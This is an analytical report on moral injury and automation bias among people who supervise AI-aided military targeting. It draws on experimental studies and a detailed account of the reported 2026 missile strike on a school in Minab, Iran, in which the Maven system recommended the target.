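Some writers would object to delegation even if it protected every supervisor. In *Army of None*, Scharre writes that "someone should bear the moral burden of war", and asks what sort of people we would be if we handed it to machines. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, he asked whether there would be more killing if nobody felt responsible for it. He suggested that PTSD and moral injury might be good in one respect, because they mean that "we are moral actors", but added there were no easy answers.

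Part of this concern is that delegation may weaken moral restraint. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) argues that conscience often makes people spend more time on moral decisions, and that people who run AI systems can avoid guilt by wrongly placing the burden on the program. Renic and Schwarz make a similar argument, drawing on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. Kelman found that inhibitions weaken when an authority approves the violence, when routine leaves few occasions for moral questions, and when people stop seeing the victims as human. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons strengthen all three tendencies because operators defer to a machine that seems cleverer than they are, each person attends to one small task, and the target reaches them as a pattern in data.

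They also point to Barack Obama's remark that the machinery of drone strikes "started becoming too easy", so that he had to impose reforms. They accept that human soldiers often fail to show restraint, but object that a machine can't recognise a reason to relent and that the people around it lose opportunities to recognise one. Enemark argues that if killing by drone can injure the people who carry it out, governments have one more reason to use it sparingly. He doesn't claim that soldiers have a duty to suffer, and none of these arguments implies it.

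Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, comes closer to describing a duty. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, Filler holds that leaders who use violence to prevent a greater evil are still responsible for the harm they do. AI can become a "moral car wash" that lets them see a killing as technically authorised rather than as their own act. Filler wants the burden to stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. But refusing to use AI can also be wrong. A commander who chooses a less precise method because it feels morally safer accepts civilian deaths she could have avoided.

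The obvious reply to Scharre is that suffering has no value in itself. The well-diggers' families gain nothing if the lieutenant drinks heavily for ten years and can't face her children. She could answer their questions and press for compensation without being ill, and would probably do it better. If her suffering were good in itself, a therapist would be wrong to relieve it, and none of these writers suggests that.

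Scharre could accept this and still value the capacity for remorse, which may always carry some risk of injury. One way to test the idea is to consider drugs that numb emotion, which MacIntosh thinks could help with moral injury under some conditions. Giving one to a suicidal veteran seems humane, but giving one to every supervisor at the start of a shift seems sinister, even to somebody who sees nothing good in suffering. The drug might also remove the feeling that makes a supervisor hesitate over a truck she isn't sure is a target. Software that had the same effect would deserve the same suspicion.

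Even if someone ought to bear the burden, it needn't be the supervisor. Riesen complains that young adults already carry much of the moral burden of their countries' wars. Filler points out that the US Navy relieves a captain of command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep, because command includes responsibility for how others do their work. By that standard, the person who ought to be most troubled about the well-diggers may be the general who gave a lieutenant eighty targets to review in one night.

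### Likely effects at each step

No published study directly compares moral injury in people who carry out a targeting step with moral injury in people who supervise a machine that does it. The table therefore contains inferences. It compares the two groups per strike, so it doesn't account for any increase in the number of strikes. "Indirect" evidence comes from drone crews, other veterans or laboratory tasks, and "argument" means nobody has tested the claim.

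| Step given to software | Guilt | Witnessing | Betrayal | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Little change, unless she later learns what the software missed | Lower, with fewer hours spent watching strangers | Slightly higher, if others hid the limits of the search | Argument |
| Identifying | Lower at first, but may return when a mistake comes to light | Lower, if she sees one image instead of days of video | Higher, because she may have acted on a false picture | Weak and indirect for guilt and witnessing; argument for betrayal |
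| Selecting | Lower if she has only one option; otherwise uncertain | Little change | Higher, if someone loosened the criteria without telling her | Indirect for guilt; argument for the rest |
| Engaging | Probably lower, though regret may remain | Unchanged, or higher if she can see the strike but not stop it | Higher, if the weapon attacks something she was told it would spare | Indirect for guilt and witnessing; argument for betrayal |
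| Assessing | Lower or delayed, because she may not learn whom the strike killed | Lower, if she no longer has to inspect the bodies | Higher, if a report concealed civilian deaths | Weak and indirect for witnessing; argument for the rest |

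## What decides whether a supervisor catches a wrong target

A supervisor's feelings about her part in a strike matter to the people on the ground if they change how she handles a bad nomination. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-aided targeting (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval can fail because a supervisor doesn't look properly, looks and sees nothing odd, or notices something odd and lets it go.

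### Examining, seeing and acting

Her chance of stopping a wrong strike is the product of three chances:

chance of catching = chance she examines the target × chance she sees the error if she examines it × chance she acts if she sees it

Suppose she examines half of the wrong targets, sees the error in 60 per cent of those, and acts on 80 per cent of the errors she sees. Then:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24

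Out of 100 wrong targets, the supervisor examines 50, recognises 30 as wrong and stops 24. The other 76 strikes go ahead, although none of the three success rates (50%, 60% and 80%) looks scandalous by itself.

Examining a target here means comparing the nomination with something other than the software's verdict, so clicking on a yellow box doesn't count. A target can also be wrong in ways that no image shows. Even if a truck really is a launcher, destroying it might turn a village against the army that needs its help. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser answers whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser answers whether it should.

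The table shows how different pressures could affect each part. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Examines | Sees the error | Acts | Catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Very little time | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| Poor information about the target | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Feels little responsibility | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| Fears blame for delaying strikes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
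| Fears blame for civilian deaths | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.38 |

Time pressure affects the first two parts, because it makes her skip some targets and hurry over others. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes "accept-and-forget" thinking, in which fast output leads people to assume the machine has already checked the answer. Missing information mainly affects the second part. A weak sense of responsibility probably affects the first, since it gives her less reason to ask for another image. Fear of blame could help or harm, depending on what her superiors punish.

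A decline in one part can cancel an improvement in another. If her commander orders her to examine every target but gives her no extra time, she might see errors half as often, and she would still catch only 24 per cent of wrong targets (1.0 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24). The weakest part has the most room for improvement. She would catch 30 per cent if she acted on every error she saw, but 48 per cent if she examined every target as carefully as she now examines half of them.

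If two reviewers with the same abilities worked independently, the second would raise the chance of a catch from 24 per cent to about 42 per cent (1 − 0.76²). But Beyer's experiments found that people feel less control over a result when somebody else could have acted, and each reviewer might leave the checking to the other. If each one's chance of a catch fell below about 13 per cent, the pair would be less likely to catch a wrong target than one reviewer working alone. They would also tend to miss the same things if they relied on the same blurred image.

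The formula leaves out correct targets. Suppose four nominations on a list of eighty are wrong. Two supervisors each reject two of the wrong ones, but one also rejects two correct targets and the other rejects twenty. Both have caught half of the errors. The first is better at telling wrong targets from correct ones, while the second is mostly more hesitant. Hesitation can spare civilians nobody knew were there, but it can leave twenty launchers free to fire. Distrust of a machine can also kill civilians. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

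### Advice that people could not check

Two older experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily civilians accept a machine's advice about military targets. The researchers gave a simulated drone mission to 135 people at a university and then to 423 people online. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, after which the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

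When the robot disagreed, people in the first experiment changed their identification 58 per cent of the time and their decision about whether to kill 62 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, which was online, both figures were about 67 per cent. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. People changed their answers most when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who changed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, against 66 for those who didn't. People were also less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", so they seem to have taken the task seriously.

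Holbrook and colleagues call this deference to the robot overtrust. The robot's advice was worthless, but participants could not find that out, because the symbol was gone and nobody told them whether they had been right. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Deferring was sensible for anyone who believed the robot was more able, even though that belief was false. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so people might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger.

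In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), about 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance that people would change their answer was 19 per cent for those least familiar with AI, rose to a peak of 29 per cent as familiarity grew, and fell to 22 per cent for those most familiar. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more likely to defer to it than no knowledge. An officer who has just taken a short course on her targeting software could be near that peak.

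People who were worse at the task also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. The rate was about 3.5 percentage points higher in harder rounds, but these rounds could involve both less time and more hidden features, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

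Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. The nine-country results are therefore better evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of who is misled by it. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring who is misled, using a test with real and synthetic faces. People with a positive view of AI seemed to be at greater risk of being misled by its guidance, according to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*.

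### Newer results from soldiers and cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. In the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for practice scores, age and other differences.

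The cadets may have learned at West Point how to treat such advice, as the researchers suggest. But the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets had chosen military careers. The comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effects of these other differences.

The study also reports that both groups rejected right advice about 45 per cent of the time, and concludes that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 per cent figure is doubtful. The researchers write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they report 516 such rounds for the cadets. But each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524, easy rounds with AI advice, contradictory or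 not. The count seems to include nearly all of them. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would count as having rejected right advice, and the figure would be a poor measure of distrust.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real military targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software. The gap was especially clear when many civilians were likely to die, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the team found no evidence of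 automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

The result is evidence against the common assumption that officers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But it only shows how often people approved strikes, and a supervisor can be wary of software without being able to tell its good nominations from its bad ones. Participants in a study also know that somebody is watching their choices and that no commander is waiting for the target list.

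Australian officer cadets seemed to ignore AI labels altogether when deciding whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets short films of a stranger approaching a friendly soldier with an object such as a rifle or a camera. Some films carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a significant difference to whether the cadets shot the right people. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and 81 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

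These results conflict less than they seem to, because the participants had different amounts of evidence. Holbrook's participants relied on a fading memory and mostly deferred to the bad advice. The West Point cadets, who had a few seconds with a picture that contained the answer, mostly kept to their own judgment. The Australians could see the rifle being raised. If this explains the difference, a supervisor's resistance to bad advice depends heavily on whether she has evidence of her own. The lieutenant had only the software's image of the drilling rig, so whatever her training, her position was closer to that of Holbrook's participants than to that of the Australians.

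### The moral buffer

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings argues that a weapon's interface can make a supervisor less careful by creating a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. She thinks the danger grows when users treat the interface as a legitimate authority. Cummings also helped develop the idea for weapon controls in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design*.

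Dobos and colleagues explain how a buffer could lead to mistakes. A person who follows the machine can share the blame for an error with the system and whoever authorised it, but if she overrules the machine and is wrong, she bears the blame alone. She may therefore follow it to protect herself, even when her own judgment is better.

The argument depends on two claims, that the interface makes killing feel less like one's own act and that people then check less. There is some evidence for the first, since the Belgian cadets felt less responsible when software summarised the risks or recommended an answer. But drone crews also work through a screen, and many feel close to the people they watch. A video of a man eating with his family and a yellow box are both interfaces, so a buffer would have to depend on what the screen shows.

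The second claim has weaker support. The Belgian cadets chose nearly as well when they felt less responsible, but their software gave sound advice, so they had no bad recommendations to catch. In Holbrook's experiments, people who thought the robot was more intelligent deferred to it more often. The researchers take this as a sign that participants changed their minds at least partly because they trusted the robot's competence. Participants might also have wanted to escape blame, but nobody in the experiment was going to blame them. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat more when they act through a machine, which fits the idea of a buffer, though deliberate cheating is different from careless checking.

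A direct test would give two groups of officers the same target nominations, some of them wrong. One group would see only boxes on a map, and the other would also see people moving about near each target. If the second group caught more errors, the researchers would still have to check whether seeing people had made the officers care more or had given them evidence about the target. Seeing men unload drilling pipe from a truck, for example, would do both, because it would show who might be killed and suggest that the truck was civilian.

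### Answerable for what?

Holding people accountable can reduce the errors they make when using automation. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave participants a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Some errors were omissions, in which people missed a problem because the aid gave no warning, and the researchers traced these to lapses of attention. Others were commissions, in which people followed a wrong instruction, partly because they neglected contrary information and partly because they believed the aid's judgment was superior.

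An earlier paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* (1996), studied students and commercial pilots in simulated flights. In both groups, people who considered themselves accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. This is some of the best evidence that felt responsibility affects the first part of the model. But conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more, so the feeling may not cause the checking. Pilots also know that they may die if the automation is wrong, a risk the lieutenant doesn't face.

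The benefit depends on what people have to answer for. A supervisor who must explain why she believed a truck was a launcher has a reason to look for evidence, but pressure to explain why she cleared only thirty targets last night gives her a reason to stop looking. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that institutions that prize throughput will narrow a commander's choices long before the commander knows there was a choice to make. Accountability for accuracy could also fail if a service checks only the strikes that went ahead. Supervisors would soon learn that nobody asks about real launchers they rejected, and could protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful.

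Fear of blame is most likely to matter after a supervisor has seen an error, when she knows what she ought to do but may have to contradict a superior. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* compared officer cadets with civilians who disobeyed an experimenter's orders. Cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed, even when they did so to help someone. The researchers suggest that disobedience may be a more complex decision for cadets, one they don't fully see as their own. This suggests that an officer may not feel the veto is fully hers even when the rules give it to her, though the measure was indirect and doesn't show that cadets are less likely to refuse.

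### What distress might do to judgment

Past strikes and long shifts could affect how a supervisor feels, and so change how she checks the next target. This report has no direct evidence on this about people who supervise targeting software, so it relies on evidence from other kinds of work.

Fatigue is the least speculative case. Sleep-deprived people react more slowly and miss more of what they are watching for, and drone pilots have high rates of sleep disorders. In the model, fatigue would make a supervisor less likely to examine a target and less likely to see what is wrong with it. The problem may be worst for someone who only watches an autonomous weapon. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* warns that monitoring a weapon until impact, ready to abort, can carry a high likelihood of human error even apart from fatigue.

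A study of doctors suggests how burnout and guilt might affect supervisors. In *Association of Perceived Medical Errors With Resident Distress and Empathy* (2006), Colin West and colleagues surveyed 184 junior doctors every three months. Doctors who reported a major error were more distressed afterwards, and distressed doctors were more likely to report an error later. If the same held for supervisors, a wrong strike could make the next one more likely. But the study relied on the doctors' own reports, and a doctor who already feels guilty may be quicker to call something an error. The study also didn't measure moral injury.

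Guilt could affect a supervisor's later decisions in several ways. After learning about the well-diggers, the lieutenant might ask for a second image of every truck, which would make her more careful. She might reject every truck, which would make her more hesitant and leave real launchers in place. Or she might avoid looking closely at pictures with people in them, because they remind her of the one she got wrong, and so catch fewer wrong targets than before. Litz's account of guilt as a prompt to make amends fits the first outcome, and his account of shame and withdrawal fits the last. But both accounts concern how people live with a past act, and neither predicts how they will read later images.

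Devitt likewise expects some operators to disengage from their work and others to feel overly responsible for technology that is only part of a complex system. A disengaged officer could be hard to notice because she would approve targets at a steady rate and report no distress, which her commander might mistake for excellent performance.

To find out which of these effects occurs, a service would have to track how many wrong targets and how many right ones each supervisor rejects, before and after she learns of a mistake. Counting only the strikes she stops would not distinguish a careful officer, who rejects more wrong targets, from a frightened one, who rejects more right ones too.

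### Remedies, and what they cost the supervisor

There is little experimental evidence that having a supervisor judge a target before she sees the machine's assessment is enough to overcome automation bias. Holbrook's participants and those in the aircraft studies all judged first, and many still gave way to the machine's advice. None of these studies had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so judging first may still help somewhat. Past exposure to a biased AI can also distort a first judgment. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with one kept making the same kind of error after the researchers took it away. If the software chooses which trucks appear on the lieutenant's screen, that choice also reveals its assessment before she judges. A service could hide the assessment by mixing in trucks that the software had passed over, but there would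 be more pictures to review. Judging first might also add to her distress, since it would leave a record that she had first said "drill" and then changed her answer because of the machine's advice.

A contrary opinion may work better than an earlier one. After 30 of the cadets in Tossell's study changed their answer to the moral dilemma, their adviser recommended the opposite, and 28 changed again. Just over half ended up where they had started. Tossell and colleagues conclude that such systems should present competing values at the same time. A targeting screen, for example, might show the best evidence that the truck is a drilling rig beside the best evidence that it is a launcher. However, the dilemma had no factual error to find, and some cadets may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

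Capping the number of targets per hour would give supervisors more time for each decision. A supervisor who reviews eighty nominations in an eight-hour shift has six minutes for each, while one who reviews twenty has twenty-four. The case for a cap rests more on this arithmetic than on experiments, because the aircraft studies changed time and visibility together and none of the experiments described here tested a cap. Extra minutes help only if the supervisor can use them to call a scout or find another picture. A cap would probably also ease strain, because each supervisor would be less hurried and take part in fewer strikes.

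Another argument for a cap doesn't depend on mistakes. Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany point out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that limited capacity has been one reason armies hold back. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human process might find a hundred lawful targets in a year while an AI system finds fifty in a day. Even a supervisor who caught every error could then take part in far more destruction. One objection is that a commander under fire will not accept a limit that leaves known launchers unstruck, and would bring in more reviewers or suspend the limit.

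The crew of a missile-defence gun such as Phalanx have to decide in advance, so a cap can't help them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls this "prior control", which could include limits on where and when the gun may fire. Prior control may spare the operator a hopeless task, though the person who set the limits might later feel responsible for the result.

Showing a supervisor how old a picture is, where a claim came from and how uncertain it is would help her see errors she can't see now. The NZ Herald reported that intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. A reader of such a report can't know which parts need a human check. But more information can make people trust a system more without making them better at judging it. In the Israeli experiments, detail closed the gap between software and human officers, which is an improvement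 only if it helped people approve the right strikes. In a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Romeo and Conti favour designs that make people verify the output independently, and warn that simplistic explanations can encourage misplaced trust.

The West Point experiment shows how a label could mislead. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training". The advice was right or wrong at random whatever the label said, so the label gave them no good reason to trust it more, although the researchers treat the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. A targeting system should therefore display error rates from tests under similar conditions rather than a general assurance. Honest figures could make a supervisor's work harder to bear. If the screen gives a 30 per cent chance that the truck is not a launcher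 and she approves the strike, she can't later tell herself that nobody knew. But the figures would also protect her from discovering that her own side had hidden the risk.

Real freedom to refuse affects the last part of the model. A supervisor needs permission to hold a target, and she needs to know that a reasonable refusal won't damage her career. Faas and colleagues didn't test whether such freedom makes supervisors catch more errors. In the worked example, it could raise the catch rate from 24 to at most 30 per cent. The increase would be much larger in a unit where people often see errors and keep quiet. Freedom to refuse should also make supervisors feel less trapped in something wrong, but it may increase their guilt, because an officer who could have refused can't say she had no choice.

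Planted test errors could show which part of the supervision is failing. Airports already insert images of fictitious weapons among the X-ray images their screeners watch. A targeting service could likewise insert false nominations and record whether the supervisor opened a second source, whether she marked the target as doubtful, and whether anyone stopped the strike. Indirect evidence suggests this might also keep people alert. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reports that people make more automation errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Supervisors might therefore need planted errors more as the software improves and they see fewer real ones.

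A handful of tests would not be enough to measure how often a supervisor catches errors. If she caught 6 of 25 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 45 per cent. If a whole unit caught the same share in 300 tests, the margin on the unit's rate would be about five percentage points either way. The service would also need a reliable way to stop a false nomination from reaching a weapon.

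Planted errors may strain the supervisor more than any other remedy. She could approve a strike, believe for a minute that she had killed a family, and then learn that it was a test. She might reasonably feel betrayed if nobody had told her about the tests. If she did know, she might wonder whether each doubtful truck was real and take a real one less seriously. Announcing the programme in advance, explaining each missed error soon afterwards and keeping the results out of promotion files would reduce these harms. She could also learn from the explanations that she misreads drilling rigs, before that mistake kills someone.

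## How responsibility was spread in recent AI-aided strikes

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. American records still listed the building as part of the naval base next door. In the years before the strike, many people had a chance to correct the record or question the target. Press reports, which rely heavily on unnamed officials, have identified most of those chances.

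Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, has named 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. A UN fact-finding mission gives the same figures. In April the local prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, counting an unborn child. Iranian state media reported the highest toll, 182 dead, of whom 168 were children and 14 adults. It may have mistaken the total for the number of children, because the prosecutor described 168 as the earlier total for all the victims.

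The United States hasn't formally accepted responsibility for the Iran school strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

### An old record and a lost note

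The school building once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images show that it was walled off between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The school had also posted photographs of its pupils online for years. Erfan's partisan newsletter summarizes a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation in detail, but its headline overstates the case, because the Pentagon has published no findings.

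The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the American target database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report from June, reports that the military reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry. Any of those reviewers could probably have prevented the strike years in advance by correcting the entry, because a site identified as a school comes off the target list.

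Outdated imagery, which reporters usually blame, may be only part of the explanation. The New York Times found that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the playground was already visible from above. Someone may have had a picture of a school and not recognised it as one.

One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. The note never reached the commanders, and it is unclear from the accounts whether the analyst knew it wouldn't. The analyst knew the most important fact about the building but apparently had no say over the target list. The people who ran the databases could have connected them, and had reason to, since American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. But nobody has reported that they knew anything about Minab.

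### Missing reviewers and bypassed warnings

Specialists in civilian harm might have caught the mistake later. According to Michigan Public (2026), they help commanders plan strikes and check that targets are military, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut their teams by 90 per cent. At Central Command, the team shrank from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said that no such specialist reviewed the Minab site. Even a full team might have missed the error, since ten people dividing a thousand targets would have had a hundred each, but they would have been looking for this kind of error and could have started long before the war.

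In July, CNN reported a more direct failure. According to Reed's *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), three sources said senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to prepare targets. Two of the sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

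If CNN's sources are right, these commanders could have held back every target with an old file until somebody had looked at a new picture, a power the 2019 analyst lacked. They seem to have known the list was out of date, but there's no evidence they knew it included a school. Under Devitt's distinction, that could still make them reckless.

American targeting doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. In its June report, the newspaper couldn't establish whether Central Command had vetted its targets, though the command did review them before the war. CNN's account, about a week later, suggests that Central Command had not vetted some of them.

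This account is also in some tension with what Semafor reported in March. Albergotti wrote that reviewers working from outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. If they had noticed something odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Both accounts could be true if the warnings reached senior commanders but not the people examining the images. A reviewer who never saw the warnings would then bear much less blame than the officer who dismissed them.

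### What the software contributed

In early accounts, sources largely blamed people rather than AI. On 11 March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human failing in war. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas staff would have chosen a fixed site like the Minab base well in advance.

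By September, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review had told Bloomberg that Maven recommended the site for the first day's attacks, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They said Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much.

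Both versions could be true. People could have put the base on a list years ago, and Maven could then have drawn on that list to recommend the school as a target for 28 February. On this reading, the error was already in an old file, and the software helped carry it into a plan of attack so quickly that there was little time to catch it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that such systems amplify existing failures. The role of Claude, the language model inside Maven, is still unknown. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive has said that he doesn't know whether or how the military used Claude to select targets in Iran.

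Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site. This may be a case of automation bias, but it also resembles Darley and Latané's intercom experiment, in which a student might assume that somebody else had gone for help. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the staff were counting on the software to check the intelligence, and the company thought this was the military's job, nobody may have taken responsibility for checking it.

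### Approval and launch

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This was an opinion, but Bloomberg also describes Maven as informing a human decision and doesn't report that it ordered the attack. None of the accounts includes the name of the person who approved the school as a target or the time that person spent on it. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said that the systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

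Whoever launched the missiles probably had a set of coordinates and no view of the building. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, said she was standing in the schoolyard with her preschoolers when the first missile struck the steps. The staff had heard that war had begun and were phoning parents to collect their children. After the first explosion, the principal moved a group of pupils into the prayer room, which the second missile hit less than a minute later.

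A Reaper crew watching the yard that morning would probably have seen the children, but no report mentions anyone watching live video. As in older long-range attacks, the attackers apparently lacked the close view of victims that troubles drone crews and sometimes lets them stop a strike.

Under Naumov and Tao's test, the officer who approved the strike is responsible for the deaths because refusing would have prevented them. Any senior commander who could have taken the site off the list is also responsible. The 2019 analyst is not, because writing a note couldn't guarantee that anyone would read it. Responsibility in this strict sense may therefore fall on only a few people, even though many more contributed to the mistake.

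Sharing responsibility did not necessarily make any of them feel less responsible. In the laboratory experiments, people knew that somebody else was listening, giving orders or sharing the task, whereas the analyst and the commander at Minab acted seven years apart and may never have heard of each other. Staff who used software to help prepare a thousand targets were in a situation closer to the experiments, but nobody has published anything about how responsible they felt.

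### An unpublished inquiry

Within a week of the strike, military analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the third stage, a review of all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official said that a separate investigation was meant to replace this review. One of CNN's sources disagreed, saying that both could have gone ahead at the same time.

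A general from outside Central Command led the separate investigation and submitted a report in April. Central Command still had it in July. The official said the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections. The report had been all but finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 23 October it was still unpublished, and the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

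The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, so a record exists of what some of them knew at the time. Cohen's sources say that Central Command has "locked down" this material and lets only a handful of officers see it. No one has told the press on the record that they reviewed or approved the target. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who had worked on protecting civilians, told ProPublica that he couldn't help thinking of what-ifs as he followed the news, but he had no part in the attack. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether anyone in the chain suffered a moral injury.

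The secrecy may do other harm. Sharing the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran avoid the same mistake. People in the chain may also be unable to learn what part they played. And outsiders can't judge whether the inquiry blames those who had the most control or makes a junior officer a moral crumple zone.

### The case for more automation

Minab can also be used to argue for giving software more to do. Albergotti thinks that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than a human team, and that even an internet search would have turned up the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. This seems right for this kind of error, because public sources showed that the building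 was a school, and software can check hundreds of addresses without the lapses in attention that people have.

Central Command has since made dozens of changes to the system with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for updating information on old targets before a strike. But the software still can't correct the authoritative database, so an error that one analyst catches could reappear in a later target list.

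If CNN's sources are right, the system produced warnings before the strike and commanders bypassed them. An automatic cross-check makes it more likely that somebody sees an error, but it does nothing directly to make them act on it.

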